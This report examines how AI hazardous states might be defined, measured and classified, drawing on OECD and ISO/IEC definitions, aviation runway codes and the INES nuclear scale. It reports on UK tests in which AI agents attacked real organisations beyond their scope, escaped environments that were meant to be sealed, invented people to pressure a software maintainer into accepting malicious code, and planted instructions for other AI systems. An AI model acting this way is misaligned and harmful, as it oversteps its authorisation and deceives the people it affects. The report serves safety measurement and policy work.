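# Standardised Measurement and Reporting of AI System Hazard States

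## Hazards, incidents and hazardous states of AI systems

A hazardous state of an AI system is a condition of the system and its setting from which harm can plausibly follow, whether or not any harm occurs. A customer-service program with permission to issue refunds of any size is in such a state even if it has never paid one in error. To compare hazardous states across companies and countries, engineers and regulators need to agree on what counts as a hazard, how to measure it, how to grade it and what to report. Aviation and nuclear power have long had such arrangements. AI has only separate parts of one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has published definitions; a joint committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC is drafting a standard for incident reports; companies and government institutes run behavioural tests; and some jurisdictions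 have passed reporting laws. No international standard yet appears to cover all four needs.

Definitions of even the basic terms vary, so the same occurrence can be a hazard in one document and an incident in another. A count of hazards or incidents therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

### From state to event to harm

Safety engineers distinguish harm from the conditions and events that can lead to it. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC Guide 51, 2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability, which depends on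 exposure, on whether the hazardous event occurs, and on the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm.

In an invented example, a company tidies its customer database with an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools. The agent has permission to delete records and sometimes deletes ones the company needs. The hazardous state is the error-prone agent together with this permission. The event is a wrongful deletion, and the harm is the permanent loss of the records, which a backup may prevent. Guide 51 gives no formula for the probability of harm, but the simplest one multiplies its elements. If the agent does 1,000 jobs a week, wrongly deletes records in one job out of 500, and the backup restores them nine times out of ten, the company should expect 1,000 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.2 permanent losses a week, or one every five weeks.

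In most weeks, then, nobody at the company would see any harm, even though the agent makes an average of two dangerous mistakes a week. A second company, with an agent ten times as reliable and no backup, would have the same expected loss, but it would be in a different hazardous state and need a different remedy. Nobody could distinguish the two companies using records of harm alone, which is the main reason to measure the earlier links of the chain.

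The example depends on the difference between a model, which is the trained network, and a system, which is the model together with its tools, permissions, safeguards and users. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, describes a system as an arrangement of parts that together show a behaviour the individual parts do not. The database hazard fits that description because the model cannot delete anything until someone connects it to the database, and the permission has no effect until something uses it.

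Learned models are harder to check than most machinery. An inspector can compare the pressure in a boiler with the pressure its designers allowed for. But according to the same technical report, machine learning developers work less from a specification and more from data, so there may be no document that defines what the model should do with each input. If the model keeps learning in use, its behaviour also drifts from what testers examined.

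### Three meanings of "hazard"

Guide 51 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", the broadest of the definitions in use. A model with strong hacking skills meets this definition even on a computer with no network connection, just as poison does in a sealed drum. This breadth is useful for listing possible concerns but less useful for measurement, because a potential source of harm has no obvious beginning or end.

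System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety analysis method used on aircraft and other complex systems, starts from the state of the whole system. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under particular worst-case environmental conditions. The analyst first draws a boundary around the parts the designers have some control over. In the handbook's nuclear example, a release of radioactive material, a nearby city and the wind direction may all contribute to loss of life, but the engineers control only the release, so the release is the hazard, even when the wind carries the material away from people.

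The handbook excludes two things from its definition of a hazard that matter for AI: component failures and states that a system must enter to do its job. For example, a brake failure is a possible cause of a hazard, while the hazard itself is an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard either, even though it can end in loss of life, because aircraft have to fly to do their job. The same arguably applies to an AI agent with internet access, since many useful tasks require it.

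The STPA definition is appealing because an observer can check for a hazard without waiting for an accident. One of the handbook's examples is a breach of the minimum separation between aircraft in flight, a distance that controllers in two countries can measure and agree on. The definition's weakness is the system boundary. Leveson and Thomas call the system an abstraction that the analyst conceives, and analysts who control different parts of the same arrangement may well draw the boundary in different places.

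The OECD wrote its definitions specifically for AI and based them on harm. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. An AI hazard requires no actual harm, only that the development, use or malfunction of the system "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". The OECD's list of harms is much broader than Guide 51's and includes injury to health, including mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights and of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. For example, a recruitment system that rejects applicants because of their race causes harm under the OECD's definition but, on a strict reading,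 not under Guide 51.

The OECD definition includes both events and circumstances, so it covers the database agent's standing permission as well as each deletion that the backup reverses. Perset and Aranda add that hazards are "not simply AI models in general" and include elements of a system's design, training and operating context. The OECD test is looser than STPA's in that harm need only be plausible, whereas an STPA hazard must lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. It is stricter in that a flaw that causes harm only through a very unlikely series of coincidences could count as a hazard under STPA but fail the plausibility test. The term "hazardous state" combines STPA's concept of a state with the OECD's plausibility test.

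### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as AI hazards, but the ISO/IEC committee has so far classified them as AI incidents. Its working draft of the reporting standard, which project editor Garris presents in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, defines an AI incident as an event that "results or can result in harm", with a note that includes near misses.

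| What happens | OECD term (Perset and Aranda) | ISO/IEC draft term (Garris) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes records and nobody can restore them | AI incident | AI incident |
| The agent deletes records and the backup restores them all | AI hazard | AI incident |
| The agent has the permission and is prone to error, but has deleted nothing yet | AI hazard | No incident, since no event has occurred |

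Two countries with identical experience could therefore publish very different numbers of incidents. The bottom row matters more for hazardous states, because the draft's central term excludes them until something happens. The split is a little surprising, since the OECD asked the committee to turn the OECD's reporting framework into a standard and the drafters want to stay compatible with it. The split may not last, as the target date for the finished standard is October 2027. In any case, the draft covers only the fields of a report and leaves others to decide which events require one.

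### The UK tests of July 2026

A recent case is somewhat hard to fit to these definitions. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that AI agents under test had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation of hacking ability that compared two simulated computer networks, using seven models and 122 runs. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access. They had also switched off developers' usual filters against dangerous use, to find the most the models could do.

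AISI found 19 out-of-scope attempts in 10 of the 122 runs. An out-of-scope attempt is an action that an agent directs at something its operator has not authorised, whether or not it succeeds. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, made 17 of the attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The most serious attempts failed, one of them because a human reviewer rejected what the agent had proposed. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. The investigation has found no resulting harm, though some actions had what AISI calls a limited real-world effect.

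AISI called this a security incident. Under the OECD definitions it was a hazard if its limited effects fall short of harm, but the OECD sets no minimum size for harm. Under the ISO/IEC draft it was an incident either way. It is also unclear how many incidents to count. AISI catalogued 19 actions but says that they were not separate incidents and that they clustered into a few connected behaviours, most of them in one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Because the OECD definition includes a "series of events", a reporter could record everything as one entry. The same facts can therefore produce a count of one, ten or 19.

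The figures give some reason to look for the hazardous state in the model. By subtraction, Mythos 5 made out-of-scope attempts in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, against 3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none in the 44 runs of the other five models. Nobody had instructed the agents to deceive anyone. In some runs an agent went out of scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

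The case for attributing the behaviour to the setting is equally strong. In some runs AISI had misconfigured the prompt, which led the agent to wrongly treat the task as impossible within its intended scope. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. General security monitoring detected the behaviour, and nobody had built a monitor to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI accepts that its choices enabled the behaviour to some degree, and adds that the models are not commercially available in the configurations it tested. The runs were also not independent, since later agents used material that an earlier one had left behind. The 21 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere.

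Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) also covers Anthropic's review of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. The company found three incidents in which a misconfiguration gave a Claude model a route out of a supposedly sealed environment, and the model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. Three different models were involved, and they behaved differently once there were signs that the target was real. Opus 4.7 carried on. Mythos 5 noted that the attack would be real but then went back to assuming it was in a simulation. A newer research prototype stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Three cases are thin evidence, but they suggest that the same kind of misconfiguration is more dangerous with some models than with others.

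Anthropic's figure of three in 141,006 and AISI's figure of 10 in 122 are not directly comparable, so they don't show that AISI's tests were thousands of times more hazardous. Every AISI run had internet access. Anthropic's total counts all the runs it reviewed, including any in which the environment was properly sealed and the model could not reach anyone.

To separate the model's effect on behaviour from the setting's, researchers have to vary one while holding the other fixed. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) measured how 12 features of the environment changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour in 23 models across 11 test environments. They switched features such as human oversight on and off at random and kept everything else the same, running more than 600,000 evaluations according to AISI. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on the July tests,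 so how much the model and the setting each contributed there remains unknown.

The STPA definition offers the most useful answer in the meantime. Internet access alone is not a hazard, just as being in flight is not a hazard for an aircraft, and a model in a sealed environment cannot reach outsiders. The state to prevent was an agent under test that was disposed to go out of scope, could act on outsiders, and faced no control that would reliably stop it in time. AISI can change only some of those conditions. Before resuming most of its evaluations, it tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A developer that defined the system around its own work would have included training among the things to change. Both would be right about their part of the system,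 but a report that named only the model or only the permissions would mislead anyone who used a different combination of the two.

### What a shared measure needs

If hazardous states belong to combinations, one organisation can use another's figure, such as "out-of-scope attempts in 8 per cent of runs", only under certain conditions. One is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. AISI built its evaluation to measure capability, what a model can do when testers make it try. The out-of-scope attempts raised a question about propensity, how often a model does something under stated conditions without being told to. The misconfigured prompts show that a test can also measure something other than these two properties. A task that is impossible within its scope might produce out-of-scope attempts at a high and steady rate, and that rate would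 mostly describe how models respond to impossible tasks. AISI also cannot yet tell how far the agents treated the exercise as fictional, so it is unclear what their behaviour measures.

Repeatability is the agreement between results when the same people use the same procedure and equipment, in the same place and under the same conditions, within a short time. For AI agents, the results compared have to be rates, because the same model can act differently on two runs of the same task. Rates from small samples are hard to repeat. Suppose that GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate in AISI's test were one run in 35, and that the runs were independent. A repeat of all 35 runs would then find nothing with probability (34/35)³⁵, or about 36 per cent, so the same tester could report a hazard one week and none the next even though the system had not changed.

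Reproducibility is agreement between different testers. JCGM, the joint committee that maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines reproducibility conditions as including different locations, operators and measuring systems. Reproducibility is usually harder to achieve than agreement between one operator's repeated tests, because results normally vary more between operators or equipment than within one operator's repeats over a short interval (ISO, 1994). In AI testing, the equipment includes the simulated network, the tools and the prompts. Two institutes that test the same model may differ in all of these, and in who decides afterwards which actions were out of scope.

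Operators, the organisations that run AI systems, would use such a measure mainly to compare a system before and after it receives a new permission, safeguard or model version. AISI reports that its staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. A valid and repeatable test, run on each new model, would have given them an occasion to revisit it. An operator could use a private scale for these comparisons, as long as the scale stayed the same.

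Regulators have to compare systems they do not run, often using figures from organisations they do not supervise. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, expect shared reports to help policymakers identify high-risk systems, understand current and future risks, and learn from harms in other countries before they recur at home. They also argue that countries should align their reporting now because aligning it later would be costly. An OECD explainer, *Name it to tame it*, describes the aim as giving regulators across jurisdictions common reference points. Common definitions provide only part of what regulators need to compare results. A regulator who receives a rate of 3 per cent from one laboratory and 21 per cent from another may be looking at two models in one test, as in the AISI case, or at one model in two tests. The regulator cannot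 tell which without a statement of which conditions changed and which did not. JCGM's vocabulary advises anyone who specifies reproducibility conditions to provide this information as far as is practical.

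## How aviation and nuclear power report hazardous conditions

Airports and nuclear regulators already share hazard reports across borders. Airports use the Global Reporting Format of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, to describe how slippery a runway currently is. Nuclear regulators use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) to grade how serious an event was. A shared measure of AI hazards could follow either model, but the two serve different readers and depend on different kinds of knowledge.

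### From slush to stopping distance

In December 2005 a Boeing 737 landed in heavy snow at Chicago's Midway Airport, ran through the fence and struck two cars, killing a child. Earlier crews had reported "good" braking. Investigators later found that it had been poor, which lengthened the stopping distance by about 2,000 feet, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance *Aircraft Landing Performance and Runway Excursion Mitigation* (2023). At the time there was no standard way to observe or predict landing performance on runways in worse condition than wet. The FAA convened a committee to devise one, and ICAO based its own reporting format on the result. ICAO adopted the format in 2016, and it became applicable on 4 November 2021, a year late because of Covid-19.

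A trained inspector first looks at each third of the runway and records the type of contaminant, its depth and how much of the surface it covers. The inspector can judge depth with a ruler, a pencil or a finger. ACI World's *Global Reporting Format Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), a guide from the airports' association, calls this "an assessment, not a measurement".

The inspector then looks up a code from 6 (dry) to 0 (almost no braking) in a matrix. A contaminant lowers the code only if it covers more than 25 per cent of that third of the runway. The table below abridges the matrix and adds the FAA's landing-distance multipliers for a jet that does not use reverse thrust.

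| Code | Runway surface | Braking a pilot would report | Distance multiplier (FAA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Dry | – | 1.67 |
| 5 | Frost; wet; up to 3 mm of slush or snow | Good | 2.3 (grooved) or 2.6 (smooth) |
| 4 | Compacted snow at −15 °C or colder | Good to medium | 2.8 |
| 3 | Over 3 mm of snow; snow on compacted snow; compacted snow above −15 °C; "slippery wet" surface | Medium | 3.2 |
| 2 | Over 3 mm of water or slush | Medium to poor | 4.0 |
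| 1 | Ice | Poor | 5.1 |
| 0 | Wet ice; water on compacted snow; snow on ice | Less than poor | None given |

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Assessment, Measurement and Reporting of Runway Surface Conditions for Licensed Aerodromes* (2021) includes a sample report for runway 09R. Its main part reads "5/2/2 100/50/75 NR/06/06 WET/SLUSH/SLUSH". The first third of the runway is wet all over, which is code 5, and its depth is marked NR because inspectors don't report depth for a wet surface. In the middle third, 6 mm of slush covers between 26 and 50 per cent of the surface, which the inspector reports as 50. This third gets code 2 because the coverage is above the 25 per cent limit and the slush is deeper than 3 mm. The last third has the same depth of slush over a larger area and also gets code 2. A crew landing from the other end would meet the slush first, so the controller would give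 them the codes in reverse order, 2/2/5.

The crew then converts the code into a landing distance. Suppose their jet needed 3,000 feet to land and stop in the manufacturer's dry-runway tests. The FAA advises crews to plan for the worst condition they expect on the part of the runway they will use, which here is code 2. Without reverse thrust, the jet needs 3,000 × 4.0 = 12,000 feet, compared with about 5,000 feet on a dry runway. With reverse thrust, the multiplier for code 2 is 2.9 and the distance falls to 8,700 feet. These multipliers include a 15 per cent safety margin and are for crews who lack figures for their own aircraft. Given the same report, a jet like this could therefore land on a 10,000-foot runway only if it had reverse thrust. *Global methodology for assessing and reporting runway surface conditions* (Wang, 2019) summarises the ICAO rules, under which a crew should not continue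 an approach below 300 metres above the airport unless the available information indicates a safe landing.

An overrun depends on both the runway and the aircraft, just as the database hazard depended on both the agent and its permission. Under ICAO's system, the airport describes the runway without knowing which aircraft will arrive, and the manufacturer describes the aircraft without knowing which runway it will use. The crew can combine the two descriptions because both use the same code.

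The report also contains the observations behind the code, so readers can check it. ICAO's *Global Reporting Format (GRF)* (2018), which reproduces the 2016 rules, prints the same sample observations for runway 09R with the codes 5/4/3. Readers with the matrix can spot this mistake only because the observations include 6 mm of slush, which is code 2.

### Why pilots do not get friction readings

Airports have machines that measure runway friction with a test wheel, but CAA's *Contaminated runway reporting system* calls these measurements misleading to pilots because decades of research have not linked them to aircraft performance. Part of the problem is that slush and loose snow drag on the test wheel, as an ICAO official explains in Airside International's *ICAO tackles runway excursion issues*. ICAO therefore recommends reporting readings only from compacted snow or ice.

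Different machines also give different readings. According to ICAO, a friction reading depends on the device as well as the surface, and the industry has no agreed way to control uncertainty about repeatability, reproducibility and stability over time. The UK forbids airports from reporting the readings, although ICAO's 2016 format had an optional field for them. Inspectors may still use a machine to compare conditions on the same runway.

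ICAO thus chose a rough judgement over a finer number because crews can connect only the judgement to their aircraft. The same choice arises with AI tests, where a score to two decimal places is of little use to an operator if nobody knows how it relates to the model's behaviour with the operator's own tools and permissions.

### How pilots' reports correct the code

The matrix gives only an initial assessment. After landing, pilots can describe the braking in the six standard terms in the table, from "good" to "less than poor". Wang notes that commercial pilots must report braking that was worse than the airport had stated. If the code is 2 or better and two pilots in a row report "poor", the airport must reassess the runway. After a single report of "less than poor", the airport must reassess the runway and consider suspending operations on it.

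The rules make it much easier to lower a code than to raise one. A pilot's report alone can support lowering a code, but it can support raising one only alongside other evidence. Inspectors may never raise codes 2 to 5. They may raise a 0 or 1, but no further than 3, and must then check the runway frequently. If they rely on a friction machine to raise the code, the CAA expects it to show at least as much friction as a wet runway, which would be code 5. This asymmetry makes sense because a code that is too high may lead to an aircraft running off the end of the runway, which is worse than the diversion to another airport that a code that is too low may cause.

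Pilots' reports are subjective, vary with the type and weight of the aircraft, and cover only the part of the runway where the pilot braked hard. They can be badly misleading, as the "good" reports at Midway were. Even so, FAA guidance suggests that timely braking reports may deserve more confidence than the codes when conditions are steady. It also describes automated reports that use data from the aircraft.

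Every report also expires. Crews receive it in a notice called a SNOWTAM, which is valid for at most eight hours, and the airport must issue a new report whenever conditions change significantly, for example if slush deepens by more than 3 mm. The FAA attributes several overruns to crews using reports that changes in the weather had made obsolete. An AI system can change just as abruptly when its operator installs a new model version, so a report on its hazardous state would need an expiry rule too.

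### How INES rates an event

Accidents in the 1980s that attracted international media attention prompted the creation of INES. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990 so that officials in different countries could explain the seriousness of an event in the same terms. IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) gives the following levels.

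| Level | Name | Approximate release, in terabecquerels of iodine-131 or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Over 50,000 |
| 6 | Serious accident | 5,000 to 50,000 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | 500 to 5,000 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to 500 |
| 3 | Serious incident | – |
| 2 | Incident | – |
| 1 | Anomaly | – |
| 0 | Below scale: no safety significance | – |

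Each level of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below, and the boundaries for radioactive releases follow that rule. The 1986 Chernobyl accident is rated Level 7 and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident Level 5. A single death from radiation is enough for a Level 4 rating.

Officials judge each event by three criteria and use the highest resulting level. The criteria are the effect on people and the environment, damage to the barriers and controls that contain radioactive material, and damage to defence in depth, meaning the layers of protection that should prevent an accident or limit its effects. The second criterion applies only to facilities with large amounts of radioactive material.

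The manual gives the example of a fire in a graphite reactor that released 500 to 700 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 20 to 40 of caesium-137. A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second. Each terabecquerel of caesium-137 counts as 40 of iodine-131, so the release was equivalent to between 500 + 20 × 40 = 1,300 and 700 + 40 × 40 = 2,300 terabecquerels of iodine-131. A release of that size is rated Level 5, although nobody received a dose high enough to justify even Level 3 on its own.

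The manual explains that large accidents are graded by the amount of radioactive material released instead of the dose people receive, because a quick evacuation may keep doses small even after a very serious accident. A rating based on doses would make such an accident look minor.

INES also covers events that harmed nobody. At some facilities, officials estimate how bad the consequences would have been if every protection had failed, and count the independent layers that were still working. They can raise the rating by one level for problems such as a poor safety culture. Such events cannot be rated above Level 3, and can reach Level 3 only if the activity could cause an accident at Level 5 or higher. This part of INES comes closest to measuring a hazardous state, but the final number combines it with actual harm, so Level 3 can mean either that a worker suffered severe radiation burns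 or that a reactor lost much of its protection without hurting anyone.

### Why INES is a poor basis for comparison or emergency action

The IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* warns against using the scale to compare the safety of facilities, organisations or countries, because countries have different arrangements for telling the public about minor events and raters find it hard to distinguish Level 0 from Level 1 consistently. It adds that events at Level 2 and above are easier to find but so rare that their number varies a lot from year to year by chance.

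Participation in INES is also voluntary, and almost 80 states have appointed officials to run it. States are encouraged to share events at Level 2 or above, and lesser events that attract international interest. NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) Participation* (2026), a directive of the US nuclear regulator, follows the same rule. The number of minor events in the international system therefore depends partly on how much attention they attract. A count of ratings also lacks a measure of exposure, such as the miles travelled that analysts use to compare crash rates.

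The IAEA also warns against using INES to trigger emergency action. If a large release is possible but has not happened, officials normally base the provisional rating on what has happened so far. A reactor that is about to fail could therefore have a low rating when people nearby most need to leave. The rating may also come too late. The NRC's offices usually propose one within 48 hours of deciding that they can share the report, and may take longer to reach a final rating.

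INES is therefore an event rating, used mainly to inform the media and the public about something that has already happened. The runway code is a condition report for someone who is about to act and can still avoid the harm. Proposed severity scales for AI incidents are closer to INES. A severity rating for AISI's July tests, for example, would help the public understand them, but another laboratory could not use it to decide whether to give Mythos 5 internet access.

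### What depends on physics and what on agreement

The 3 mm limit for slush and water has a physical basis. A tyre can squeeze shallower fluid aside or press it into the runway's texture and still grip the surface. In deeper water the tyre may lift off, and the FAA reports braking force losses of up to 77 per cent. Tyres behave this way in every country, so an airport's code is useful to a foreign crew. The INES conversion from caesium to iodine is similarly based on the radiation dose each delivers, although the manual calls the choice of iodine as the reference "somewhat arbitrary".

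Other rules are conventions that could have been different. The −15 °C line for compacted snow comes from past North American practice, and the CAA thinks it may be very conservative. Dividing runways into thirds, requiring two "poor" reports before a new inspection and capping near misses at Level 3 are also conventions. The 25 per cent coverage limit is partly a convention, but there is evidence that aircraft still have room to stop when the contamination is just below the limit and in the worst possible place.

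AI organisations could adopt much of the procedure now, including fixed fields, observations alongside the code, expiry times and a bias towards caution. But they lack an equivalent of the tyre data. Nobody can yet convert an agent's permissions and its rate of out-of-scope attempts into expected harm in another operator's system, and a new model version could change the relationship anyway. Aviation has a precedent in hail and mud. ACI World explains that the inspector describes them in the report and gives them no code because there is no consistent data on how they affect aircraft.

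## Classifying AI hazards

Runway inspectors name contaminants from a short list shared by airports worldwide, but people who record AI hazards have dozens of competing lists. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 74 of them, containing 1,725 risks. The lists sometimes use one word for different problems. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model that leaks its training data or to a government that spies on its citizens. The average list also covers only eight of the 24 types into which the repository sorts the risks.

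The lists differ partly because their makers wanted to answer different questions. An engineer wants to know why a system failed, while a regulator may care more about who was hurt. A tester needs to know which outputs to look for, and a government needs to know which catastrophes to prepare for.

### What each taxonomy sorts by

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, designed to classify incidents in the AI Incident Database by technical cause. The database is a public archive built mainly from news reports. Annotators first identify the system's goal, such as translation, which the reports usually make clear. They then look up earlier incidents with the same goal to infer which methods the system probably used. From the goal and methods, they infer what went wrong, such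 as training data that misrepresented the real world. They tag each label "known" or "potential".

In the first 41 incidents, 51 per cent of the labels were only "potential". Annotators gave each incident an average of 1.2 goals but 3.8 failure causes, which suggests that they were often listing possible causes. Outsiders seldom know why a system failed. The look-up step also lets a wrong guess about an early incident influence the labels on later ones.

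The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, run by Slattery and colleagues, can be used without technical knowledge. Users record whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. They can also answer "other" to each question. Slattery and colleagues could apply the taxonomy to 86 per cent of their 1,725 risks, but an engineer can learn little from the answers about what to repair.

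Other taxonomies sort by harm. The framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington, requires four elements: a harm, someone or something that suffers it, an AI system, and a link between the system and the harm. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as invasion of privacy, because people in different societies agree more readily about tangible harm. It also separates "harm events", in which harm occurred, from "harm issues", in which harm nearly occurred or reasonably could have, so the framework explicitly includes hazards.

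The MIT repository's domain taxonomy has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. Its 24 subdomains mix harms, such as "increased inequality and decline in employment quality", with hazards, such as "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", a condition from which harm might follow. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a language-model classifier for the AI Incident Database. It notes that the domains have no specific categories for loss of life, financial loss or property damage, and adds ten types of harm based on CSET's work.

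AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, classifies hazards by the type of content a chatbot should not produce. Its 12 categories include violent crimes, non-violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, defamation, and hate. These categories suit testing because an assessor can judge a reply without waiting for anyone to act on it. They are less suited to agents, whose actions may matter more than the text they produce.

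The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a much shorter list, limited to risks large enough to affect society as a whole. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) summarises the list as four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Chin treats a model's capability as the hazard where he can, since the same biological knowledge can help a medical researcher or a weapon maker. This follows the broad definition in Guide 51 and matches what developers test, but it leaves the model's setting out of the hazard. The UK tests of July 2026 showed how much the setting can contribute.

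### The July tests under six taxonomies

Those tests are useful for trying out the taxonomies because AISI published unusually detailed accounts of them. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. It also planted instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might follow them. The table gives a plausible label under each taxonomy.

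| Taxonomy | Plausible label | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Goal: solve a hacking challenge. Method: language-model agent. Failure: misconfigured task ("potential") | Some agents went out of scope even with the instructions they needed |
| MIT causal | Entity: AI, or "other" because AISI's choices contributed. Intent: disputed. Timing: "other" | The deception was a means to the agent's goal but a surprise to AISI. The agents were under test, but on the live internet |
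| CSET | Harm issue, tangible | The annotator has to guess what damage the code would have done |
| MIT domain | 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals | The agent was pursuing the task AISI had set, by means AISI did not want |
| AILuminate | Non-violent crimes | AISI had asked for hacking. The problem was whom the agent targeted |
| EU Code | Cyber offence or loss of control | The attempts were small, and AISI stopped the runs within about an hour |

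Much of the difficulty in classifying this case is that no harm occurred. CSET's "harm issue" is the best fit, but the malicious code never took effect. If the maintainer had accepted it, the result could have ranged from no damage to the compromise of every program that relied on the project, so an annotator who records a type of harm is making a prediction.

In the MIT domain taxonomy, subdomains 4.2 (cyberattacks), 7.2 (dangerous capabilities) and 7.6 (risks from several agents interacting) each describe part of what happened in the July tests. The last applies because one agent left public messages offering to work with others. Slattery and colleagues accept that their domains overlap, but they put each risk in the single most relevant one. A search for multi-agent risks would therefore miss the July tests if the annotator had chosen 7.1.

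The tests were hazardous because agents had open internet access and no monitor could stop them in time. This combination is also hard to record. Goals, Methods and Failures lets annotators add new tags, so they could create one for it, but the other five have no category that fits.

This matters for the choice of remedy. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler argues that the AISI case and the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within the same two weeks arose from materially different control failures, and that conflating them will lead to the wrong fix. Sorting by harm could put all three under actual or attempted unauthorised access. But Anthropic needed better checks on environments that should have been sealed, whereas AISI needed limits on internet access that it had granted on purpose. Public monitoring seldom makes this distinction. Marko Grobelnik, Slovenia's digital champion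 at the European Commission, has complained that current monitoring has no "notion of causality" (Business Standard, 2026).

The lack of harm has also made the tests hard to classify in existing databases. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* (2026) lists software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users as allegedly harmed, although its description of the tests states that nobody identified any real-world harm. In *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's automated news monitor, a language model labelled the tests an AI incident because of the "direct attempts", while stating that none had succeeded. Under the OECD's own definition, an attempt that does no harm is a hazard.

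The monitor has also made the opposite mistake. The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) describes agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking into outside companies, but is labelled "AI Hazard". Another OECD entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), classifies Anthropic's breaches as an incident because harm had occurred.

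The labelling procedure probably explains the contradiction. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models first classify a summary of the event and then each news article about it, and the event gets the most common label among the articles. The label therefore depends on what journalists chose to write about as well as what the agents did. If two of three articles about an incident discuss what might happen next, it is labelled a hazard. The explanation attached to the "hazard" entry refers to an article about the dangers of future AI and the need for regulation.

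### How often annotators agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between two annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that occur by chance. If the annotators agree on a share *p* of cases and would agree on a share *c* by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly every case belongs in one category. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which grew out of Mylius's classifier, tags only 2 per cent of incidents as pre-deployment. Suppose the other 98 per cent are post-deployment. Two annotators who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree in about 96 per cent of cases (0.98² + 0.02²), but their kappa would be zero.

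Several studies have measured agreement on real incidents. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted production failures into four root causes. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), two researchers judged whether a language model had correctly identified the work tasks involved in incidents reported in the news. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues asked people and a model whether incidents matched two narrow questions, one about injuries involving autonomous vehicles and one about chatbots and self-harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts and eight language models classified ten incidents.

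| Judgement | Kappa between people | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause, four options | 0.89 | – |
| Work tasks involved | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Match to autonomous-vehicle question | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Match to chatbot question | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Risk level under the EU AI Act | 0.56 (weighted) | Below 0 for four of eight models at first |
| Severity of harm | 0.31 (weighted) | Above the human figure for several models |

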